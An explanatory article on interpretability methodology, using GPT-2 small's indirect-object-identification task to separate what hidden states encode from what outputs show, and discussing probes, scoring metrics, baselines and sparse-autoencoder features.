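# Evidence from hidden states and evidence from outputs in interpretability claims about GPT-2 and other small language models

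## What it means to say that a hidden state carries a decision

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations on vectors. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability study them to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of this work concerns GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers often write that the model "decides" between two answers at a certain layer, or that the hidden state there "carries" the decision. Such a statement can mean several things, and the evidence needed depends on which is meant. On some readings, it follows from the model's architecture and needs no experiment.

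### One sentence through GPT-2 small

In indirect object identification (IOI), a language model is given an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Most English speakers would continue with "Mary". The prompt names two people and repeats one of them as the giver, so the model has to supply the recipient. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made IOI a standard test for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with slots for names, places and objects, and drew the names from a list of 100.

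GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. It splits the sentence into tokens, here 13 words and a comma. For each token, it looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every later component adds its output to the running total. The hidden state after a layer is the total at that point.

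Each layer adds to the total twice. First come 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of material from those positions to the current one. Some of the head's parameters fix where it looks and others fix what it copies. Then an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, transforms the state at each position separately. For one position and one layer:

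state after = state before + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP

When the last layer has finished, the model rescales the state at the final position, the one for "to", and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. That gives every candidate token *t* a raw score, its logit *z*(*t*). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*s*)), with the sum running over all tokens *s*

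Before the first layer, the state at "to" encodes only that word and its position, so it is the same whether John or Mary is the giver. After the last layer, it determines every next-token logit. Attention heads must bring in the information about the names between these two points, because an MLP acts on each position separately. So the claim that the state at "to" carries the decision is false before the first layer, true after the last, and worth testing only in between. The claim has to name a position as well as a layer, because the states at all positions of a layer together determine whatever follows, and the claim would be trivially true of them at every layer.

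### A decision as the sign of a number

"Decision" suggests deliberation, but researchers can give it a modest operational meaning. Fix two candidates and subtract their logits:

*D* = *z*(Mary) − *z*(John)

If *D* is positive, the model assigns Mary a higher probability than John, and if it is negative, the reverse is true. The softmax makes Mary exp(*D*) times as probable as John. Wang and colleagues measured an average *D* of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1.

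This definition compares only two named tokens, so the model can "choose Mary" while giving "the" a higher probability than either name. But the definition is exact. *D* is the dot product of the rescaled final state with one fixed vector, the unembedding row for Mary minus the row for John, so the choice depends on which side of a flat boundary in 768-dimensional space that state falls. The architecture doesn't provide such a boundary for the state after a middle layer, so researchers have to find one or show in some other way that the state matters.

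### Why the experiments use small models

GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but its weights are public and experiments on it need very little compute. For *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 IOI prompts and recorded the activations in about ten minutes on a laptop. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers save, change or replace activations while the model runs.

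Small models need little compute, which also makes exhaustive tests possible. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads for IOI on 2,048 pairs of prompts, about 33 million combinations. They repeated the tests on five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. Other researchers use Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved during training, or toy transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct internal mechanism can be computed.

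Researchers also return to IOI because it has already been studied. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) includes it among its tasks because a published account assigns roles to individual heads, so a new method can be checked against a known mechanism as well as for accuracy. The drawback of reusing the same model and task is that much of what the field believes about hidden states is based on one model and one kind of sentence.

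### The circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and UC Berkeley, wrote that published account. They described a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to perform the task, containing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They found it by working backwards from the logits. They replaced a single head's contribution with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, measured how far the logit difference fell, and then looked for the earlier heads that fed the important ones. The result resembles a three-step procedure: find the names, exclude the repeated one, and output the remaining one.

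The first group of heads detects the repetition. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John", while "induction heads" attend to the word after it, with help from heads that copy each token's identity to the next position. Both kinds write a signal about the position of the first "John". At the final "to", four "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, read this signal and make later heads attend less to "John". Three "name mover heads" in layers 9 and 10 then attend to "Mary" and copy her name towards the output. Two more heads make the name they attend to a less likely output, and eight "backup" heads take over the copying if the name movers are disabled.

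What the S-inhibition heads pass on is mostly a location. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, so that the signal about John's position, the signal about his name, or both pointed the wrong way. A simple sum fitted the results:

*D* ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Inverting both signals changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured John about as strongly as it had favoured Mary.

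The name movers come after layer 8, so if this account is right, the state at "to" after layer 8 mainly encodes the position of the name to avoid, and "Mary" has not yet been copied there. Such a state could carry the decision in the sense that it settles the choice without containing the answer. The circuit is also incomplete by its discoverers' own tests. Run alone, it recovers 87% of the logit difference, and later work gives reason to doubt that it describes the model's behaviour far beyond the original templates.

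### Five claims about one hidden state

Suppose a researcher says that the state at "to" after layer 8 carries the decision for Mary. A twin sentence helps to separate the possible meanings: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. The claim could be any of these:

1. *The information is present.* The state varies with the answer, Mary or John, according to some rule, however complicated that rule may be.
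2. *The information is decodable.* A probe, meaning a small classifier that the researcher has trained on states from other sentences, labels this state "Mary" and its twin "John".
3. *The model causally uses it.* Changing only the part of the state that separates the two cases moves the logit difference towards John.
4. *The state is sufficient, or necessary, for the choice.* If it is sufficient, copying it into the run on the twin sentence makes the model choose Mary there, although everything else in that run favours John. If it is necessary, erasing the distinguishing information leaves the model unable to favour Mary.
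5. *The same mechanism serves the whole task.* The same heads, in the same roles, produce the right name for other people, places and sentence frames.

Presence is the weakest of these, and it can hold even where the output gives no sign of it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) has a neat example. Let the correct label *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the logits for the two candidates be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always picks the first candidate and is wrong half the time. Yet the second logit is −2 or −1 depending on *Z*, and anyone who reads it recovers the label perfectly. In general, the choice is computed from the logits and the logits from the final state, so information can only be lost along the way:

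*H*(*Z* | state) ≤ *H*(*Z* | logits) ≤ *H*(*Z* | choice)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have had the information for the right one.

Showing that a decision is decodable requires a probe that works, and a probe may fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong thing. If the state after layer 8 holds a pointer, a probe for "avoid the second-named person" could succeed where a probe for the answer's identity, trained across a hundred names, does badly. A successful probe is also ambiguous evidence, because it may use a direction in the state that the model's output does not depend on. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found such a gap early in the training of Pythia-6.9B. At step 512, a probe could decode from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet express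 the distinction.

Researchers most often go beyond their evidence when they infer that a model uses information because a probe can decode it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained toy models on sequences of brackets and used probes to decode nesting depth, distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which is the next one due to close. Deleting the directions the probes had found for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link that supplies the top bracket made performance collapse. These results are not fully comparable, because one intervention edits a state and the other cuts a connection. An unchanged output also does not prove that the model ignores the deleted information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that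 a second copy of the information, or another route to the output, may preserve the behaviour.

Redundancy also means that a component can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer, so neither is necessary. Real models show something similar on IOI. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) removed small sets of task-relevant directions at the repeated name, at the last token, or at both, and scored how well the models still separated the right name from the wrong one, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. In five models, removal at either place alone left scores between 0.72 and 0.97, while removal at both lowered them to 0.55 or less. The exception was GPT-2 small, the model in which the IOI circuit was first described. Removal at the repeated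 name alone was enough to lower its score to 0.52, while removal at the last token alone left it at 0.83. By this measure, the directions removed at the last token were not necessary for the choice even in GPT-2 small.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why these steps need separate support. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which places associations below the effects of interventions. Evidence from a lower rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one. Presence and decodability are associations, while use, sufficiency and necessity concern interventions. They also argue that a successful intervention shows an effect only under the conditions tested and does not identify *the* mechanism of a behaviour.

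The fifth claim therefore needs its own evidence, from many sentences at least. Extending it from one trained model to another is harder still. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of another language model that differed only in random seed. For each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when copied from a forward pass with a different answer, made the model prefer that answer more than 90% of the time. One run needed a single head and another needed five, though their accuracies on the task were similar, at 99% and 97%.

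## What the outputs alone can show

Output-level evidence consists of the logits, probabilities or generated text from running a model without changing anything inside it. Researchers have to identify a model's choice before they can say where in the model it happens, and they usually do so with this kind of evidence. It is easy to collect, and researchers can't do without it, because they also judge an edit to a hidden state by its effect on the output. But GPT-2 small produces about 50,000 logits at each position, and different ways of interpreting them can lead to different conclusions about the same run.

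### Five ways to score one answer

For the prompt about Mary and John, a researcher can choose among at least five scores:

- *Logit difference*: *D* = *z*(Mary) − *z*(John).
- *Log probability*: log *p*(Mary) = *z*(Mary) − log Σ exp(*z*(*s*)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.
- *Probability*: *p*(Mary).
- *Accuracy between named candidates*: the share of prompts on which the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one.
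- *Greedy-text accuracy*: the share of prompts on which the model, always generating its most probable next token, writes the right name first.

The logit difference and the accuracy between two named candidates, such as Mary and John, use only those two logits. Probability and log probability depend on every logit, so *p*(Mary) falls if the logit for "the" rises, even when the logits for Mary and John stay the same. Greedy-text accuracy is stricter than accuracy between the two candidates, because Mary must have the highest logit of all tokens.

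The scores also respond differently to the same change. Suppose something raises Mary's logit by 2 and leaves all the others alone. Her odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. What this does to her probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
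| 0.15% | 1.1% | about 1 point | +1.99 | +2 |
| 30% | 76% | 46 points | +0.93 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | under 1 point | +0.01 | +2 |

Judged by probability alone, the change looks important in the second case and negligible in the other two. Log probability reflects nearly all of the change when "Mary" starts out unlikely, and almost none of it when "Mary" is already by far the most likely next word.

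Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and say they trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. They reason that the residual stream is a sum, so apart from the final rescaling, the output of each head or MLP adds a fixed amount to *D*, whatever the other components have contributed. The choice of metric also matters when researchers rank components by the effect of replacing their activations.

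The logit difference has weaknesses too. It rises when Mary becomes more likely or John becomes less likely. If a model wrongly favours John, damage that pushes all its logits towards equality will raise *D* from a negative value towards zero, which looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the preference, since a *D* of 0.01 counts the same as a *D* of 5.

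Wang and colleagues reported two scores for the same 100,000 examples. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. These scores are compatible because the model can strongly favor one name over the other and still give much of the probability to other tokens. On a prompt with the average *D* of 3.56 and a probability of 49% for Mary, John would get about 1.4%, and all the other tokens would share the remaining half.

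### The scoring rule is part of the decision

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) differ by about 20 percentage points. He et al. compared only the logits of the two names and found that the model was right on 99.6% of 4,096 prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate three tokens greedily and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. They reported 79.7% accuracy on their 300 prompts.

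The gap cannot be attributed to scoring alone, because the prompts also differ. He and colleagues used 12 templates, 149 names and 16 objects, while the smaller study used four templates, 29 names and eight objects. Most of the failures in the smaller study involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the person gave away the keys, but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. Leaving out the keys would raise its accuracy to 92.5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also generated sets of prompts with four other random seeds, and accuracy across the five sets ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%.

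That still leaves a gap of about seven points between 92.5% and 99.6%, and the two studies don't show how much of it comes from the scoring rule. The rule's effect may also depend on the prompt. For example, "the" is a natural continuation of "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". First-word scoring would count it as a failure, while a comparison of the two names would ignore it. The published failure counts don't separate wrong names from other words, so this explanation is only a possibility. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in the earlier paper comes from comparing two names, so the two figures measure different things.

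A cleaner test applies both rules to the same prompts, as He and colleagues did with seven larger instruction-tuned models (0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters) on IOI, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. In the 16 combinations of model and task that they audited, the right answer had a higher logit than the designated alternative on 98.3% to 100% of prompts. In 15 of those combinations, it was also the most likely next token on 54% to 100% of prompts. The exception was a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice task, where the right letter had the higher logit on 98.3% of prompts but was the most likely next token on only 7%.

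Both rules are valid, but they define different decisions. One tests whether the model favours Mary over John. The other tests whether it favours Mary over every other token, which also depends on whether it produces a name at all. Separate parts of the model may handle the two decisions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the logit difference captures the IOI circuit well because it is insensitive to whatever makes the next token a name. A circuit found with the logit difference may therefore explain the choice between the names without explaining the generated word. Anyone who says that a hidden state carries "the decision" has to specify which decision they mean, including the scoring rule that defines it.

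### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Researchers who agree on a rule and score the model on every prompt they can think of will learn what it chooses, but not how. The model computes its logits once, after the last layer, so they don't show whether it made the choice at layer 8 or layer 10. Two models could make the same choice at different layers and produce identical logits.

He and colleagues give an exact example with two small networks of noisy on–off units. In the first, each of four units switches on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second network is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. In both, the experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the first network and from unit 3 in the chain.

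The chain simply copies the input twice. In the first network, the input spreads to units 2, 3 and 4, and each of them mixes it with the starting values of two other units. Unit 1 then combines the three results. By then each of the other starting values has entered twice and cancelled out, while the input has entered three times and survives. To compare the noise, convert each reliability *p* into 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit. These values multiply along the way:

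- first network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155
- chain: 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155

Converted back, both give an output that matches the input about 57.8% of the time, so no number of input–output trials at this delay can tell the two networks apart. Recording from inside the network can distinguish them. He and colleagues calculate that, with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit after the first step takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and recording all four units takes about four.

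The equivalence holds only for that delay, and a different measurement would reveal a mismatch. Trained language models don't match each other so exactly. The ten training runs described earlier reached similar accuracy with different numbers of attention heads, and their outputs surely differ somewhere. But task accuracy, which researchers usually report, didn't show the difference in mechanism.

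Outputs can refute a proposed mechanism. If an account of indirect object identification (IOI) predicts that the model will choose Mary, and the model reliably chooses John, the account is wrong or incomplete. But outputs alone can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same choices, so deciding between them requires examining or changing the model's internals.

### Decoding needs a baseline from the logits

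Hidden states near the end of the model must contain any information about the prompt that the output reveals. This follows from the ordering of uncertainties given earlier, known as the data-processing inequality. A probe that recovers a property of the prompt from the final state may therefore have found only information that is also in the logits.

The sign of *D* already identifies the right name on 99.6% of He and colleagues' IOI prompts, so a probe that identified it with 99% accuracy from the final state would add nothing. The probe also could not show whether it had found the correct answer or the model's own choice, because these differ on only about 16 of the 4,096 prompts. Supporting a claim about an internal decision separate from the output would require a probe that does better than the logits, or many prompts on which the model is wrong.

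Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared the answers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open text model, with a linear probe on its hidden states. They gave the model premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The probe, reading the states at layer 18, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures that were absent from the probe's training data. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

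Most of what the probe found was also in the two output logits, so its score is not strong evidence of knowledge that never reaches the output. The plain difference *z*(YES) − *z*(NO), without a trained probe, scored 0.887. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive in every case, with the distribution centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model never answered NO. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold to a value fitted on other argument structures, accuracy rose to 81%.

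The probe's advantage shrank in a larger model of the same family, with 8 billion parameters, where the probe scored 0.989 and the logit difference 0.980. Hidden states did add information on a different task, tracking an ant's moves on a grid. For short paths the probe scored 0.70 and the logits 0.59. For long paths both were close to guessing, at 0.58 and 0.54, so the probe found hardly any verdict in the hidden states.

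On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with only two logits, although the output distribution includes one for every token in the vocabulary. They therefore go too far in treating the probe's remaining advantage as information that no repair of the output distribution could recover. A study from Apple suggests that the logits they left out can matter a good deal.

### How much the other logits hold

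In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects and asked them to say in one word whether a particular object was present. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the scene, including some irrelevant to the question.

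The probes worked from several kinds of data. The richest was the hidden state at whichever layer gave the best results. Another was a tuned-lens trajectory. A tuned lens is a learned map that turns the state after each layer into provisional logits, and the trajectory here consists of the values for "yes" and "no" across all layers. The remaining kinds were sets of final logits. The smallest held the top two, in effect "yes" and "no", and the larger ones held a multiple of *L*, the model's number of layers, which was between 33 and 41. The following results concern the objects that the question did *not* ask about:

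| Data given to the probe | Colour, accuracy: Qwen3-VL / LLaVA-v1.6 / Llama-3.2-V | Number of objects, mean error: Qwen3-VL / LLaVA-v1.6 / Llama-3.2-V |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.69 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 1.10 |
| Trajectory, "yes" and "no" | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 1.11 / 1.29 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.76 / 1.78 / 1.76 |
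| Top *L* logits | 0.64 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 1.37 / 1.18 / 1.18 |
| Top 2*L* logits | 0.65 / 0.73 / 0.70 | 1.34 / 1.10 / 1.04 |
| Top 15*L* logits | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.53 | 1.66 / 1.35 / 1.07 |

The top two logits reveal almost nothing about the colours of the other objects. The top 2*L* logits, which contain as many numbers as the trajectory, reveal colour at least as well as the trajectory. For the number of objects, they do as well as or better than the trajectory in two models but much worse in Qwen3-VL. The best hidden state still reveals colour better than these logits in all three models. The hidden states therefore revealed more than the output, but comparing them with only the "yes" and "no" logits would have greatly exaggerated the difference.

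The top two logits were more informative about things that affect the answer, such as noise added to an image, which tends to change the answer from "yes" to "no". On ordinary photographs, probes that saw only these two logits estimated the noise level with an error between 0.35 and 0.85, against a baseline of 1. Probes on the best hidden states had an error of 0.02 or 0.03.

A probe's low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, whether the probe uses logits or hidden states. The top 15*L* logits include the top 2*L*, so they contain at least as much information, yet for LLaVA the accuracy on colour drops from 0.73 to 0.50 with the larger set. For Llama, the top 2*L* logits give a smaller error in the number of objects than the best hidden state does, although the model computes those logits from its final hidden state. These results don't contradict the inequality, which concerns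 the best possible decoder. A real probe learns from limited data, and Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains at least part of the decline with larger sets.

The kind of probe may matter too. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, which used small neural networks as probes. The October 2026 revision uses linear probes for hidden states and logits. It concludes that the top logits generally reveal less about background objects than a trajectory of the same size, but a similar amount about the object in the question.

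The study tested no text-only models, so its numbers don't carry over to GPT-2 small, but its design can because it doesn't depend on images. For IOI, a researcher could train three probes to predict whether the right answer is the first or the second person named. One would use the state at "to", another the logits of the two names in order of mention, and the third the top 24 logits, twice GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The researcher would test all three on the same held-out prompts. If the probe on the two names' logits did as well as the probe on the state, the state probe would be no evidence of a decision separate from the output. If the state probe did better than both logit probes, the state would hold information missing from those logits, though the model might not use it. In the study, the colours of background objects were also decodable, even though they were irrelevant to the question.

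The inequality applies to the final state, or to the states at all positions of an earlier layer taken together. It doesn't apply to the state at "to" after layer 8 alone, because later heads still bring in information from other positions. The logits may therefore reveal the right name even when that state doesn't yet contain it.

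## Decoding a decision from hidden states

The logit difference *D* is the dot product of the final hidden state with a direction fixed in training. A probe also uses a dot product, but the researcher fits its direction to a chosen label. Researchers can therefore use probes to look for any property at any layer, including layers from which the model computes no logits. This flexibility also means that a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's decision, so its accuracy means little without a careful test and several baselines.

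### Training and testing a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *p* is the probability of one of two labels, such as "the answer is the first person named". For GPT-2 small, *w* contains 768 numbers and *b* is one more. The language model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only *w* and *b*. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a standard version of the quantity to minimise:

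−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + α‖*w*‖²

Here *N* is the number of training prompts and *y* is the correct label, 0 or 1. The first term penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. The researcher chooses α using a separate set of prompts.

A probe's accuracy on its training prompts is almost useless as evidence. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always split 300 states into any two groups, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on prompts it has not seen, and every step that learns from data has to use only the training prompts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, the probe works on states compressed from 2,048 numbers to 16, and the compression is learned only from the training prompts.

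The split between training and test prompts matters too. He and colleagues built their IOI prompts in pairs that are identical except for the repeated name. A random split would put the same templates in both sets and would often separate the two halves of a pair. A probe could then score well by using cues that work only in those templates. Training on nine of the 12 templates and testing on the other three, with new names, rules out that explanation. With any split, both halves of a pair should stay in the same set.

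Leaks of this kind usually inflate a score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier results were too high because a random split had put rows from the same source item in both the training and test sets. But a leak can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. With a random split, a layer-8 probe had an accuracy of 0.244, far below chance, because the training example closest to a test case often had the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised the accuracy to 0.56. IOI pairs have the same structure, since changing the repeated name reverses the answer.

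Even a clean split leaves several explanations for a high score. Four baselines address them:

| Baseline | Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The same probe on the same states, with meaningless labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorise the task |
| Prompt text | A similar classifier that sees only the words | The label follows from simple features of the wording |
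| Logits | A classifier that sees only the output scores | The output already shows everything the probe found |
| Untrained network | The same probe on a model with random weights | The information comes from the input and the architecture, and training added nothing |

The logits have already proved hard to beat as a baseline on the YES-or-NO logic task, where they contained most of the information the probe found. The other three need more explanation.

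### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the best-known version of the random-label test. They studied ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and trained probes to predict parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

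selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe's 0.1-point gain on the real task is therefore poor evidence that it found more grammar in the vectors.

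Claims about layers also depend on whether probes are scored by accuracy or selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because control accuracy is meant to measure the probe but also depends on how easily the probe can recognise words in the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a control task on a randomly initialised model, where accuracy fell substantially. Selectivity therefore can't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

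### The prompt text

A text baseline measures how well a researcher could predict the decision from the text, without using the model's hidden states. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a well-matched baseline, a logistic regression on weighted word counts that is trained and tested on the same splits as the probe.

Classifiers based on word counts can do very well. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), word counts separated the two classes of a test set with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. The most predictive words were ordinary ones such as "choice", "would" and "write", which reflected the format of the prompts. *PRISM* (2026) includes an audit of a published probe for "test awareness", meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The probe had an accuracy of 95.1%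 on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B. Word counts from the same sentences gave 96.5%, and the most useful words included "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the hidden states represent test awareness, although they may.

A control for wording can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 100%, and it fell to chance when they removed the variation associated with the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Each kind of reasoning came from its own single dataset, so the source and the label were the same variable, and removing one had to remove the other whatever the states contained. They conclude that format explains the separation entirely,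 but the experiment shows only that this design can't distinguish reasoning from format.

For IOI, the strength of the text baseline depends on the label. In prompts about Mary and John, a classifier that counts words can always identify the correct name, because the repeated name is always the wrong answer. The same classifier can't tell whether the correct name came first or second, because "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" contain the same words. Using the name's position as the label therefore gives a more informative test. Still, no text baseline is conclusive, because GPT-2 computes its hidden states from the prompt alone, so a sufficiently powerful program could recover from the text anything that a probe finds in the states.

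The same baseline applies to methods that describe hidden states in words. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state from one model into a second model's forward pass and prompts that model to describe it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the second model to answer questions about such states. The test questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also scored 64% when it received only the original text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

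Li and colleagues then built a test that couldn't be solved from the text alone. They trained the target model on biographies of invented people, whose details were absent from the describing model's training data. Both methods scored zero, and training LIT's describing model on such biographies as well did not help. A linear probe on the target model's states correctly answered 25% of questions about people absent from the probe's training data, compared with 10% for guessing. This accuracy is modest, but it suggests that the states held facts the target model had learned and the verbal descriptions missed.

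### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. With so many regions to test, some will seem to match by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. Its methods can return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose running the same analysis on many random copies of a network and computing

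*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

They applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained model. Their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies at any layer, though the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

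Failing this test doesn't mean the information is absent. A word's identity is strong evidence of its part of speech, and random layers preserve that identity. The untrained baseline measures what training has added to the information already in the input. Sometimes training adds a little. When Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the initial word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end.

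The architecture suggests why probes do so well on random networks. The residual stream preserves the initial vector at each position, and even random attention heads mix in vectors from earlier words. In an untrained GPT-2, the state at "to" could therefore contain a rough count of each earlier word. For prompts about Mary and John, these counts are enough to identify the answer, so a probe might decode "the decision" from a model that chooses between the names at random.

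Méloux and colleagues call passing their test a low bar. A probe that does better on the trained model than on an untrained network has found information that training made easier to decode, but the trained model may still not use it.

### One feature and the word "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked inside GPT-2 small for signs of the failures in their 300 IOI prompts, most of which involved "the keys". They recorded the residual stream at the input to layer 8, before the name mover heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then rewrote the state's 768 numbers as 24,576 features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they averaged every feature over the last three tokens and compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. Their measure was Cohen's *d*:

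*d* = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / pooled standard deviation

After correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest was feature 17,491, with *d* = 2.93. Its activation averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, labels it as relating to cryptographic keys. The label suggested an appealing mechanism in which the phrase "the keys" evokes the cryptographic meaning and disrupts the choice of a name.

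The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same numbers as among the 45 "keys" prompts. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", the three averaged tokens include "keys" itself, so the feature was indicating that the word was present. The cryptographic label is also doubtful. The tokens whose logits the feature raises most include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Moghadasi and Ghaderi connect these with cryptography, but each also forms a common word after "key", as in "keystroke".

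Their counts are enough to work out a text baseline. Suppose a classifier predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys". It catches 42 of the 61 failures and correctly passes 236 of the 239 successes, which gives an AUC of

(42/61 + 236/239) / 2 ≈ 0.838

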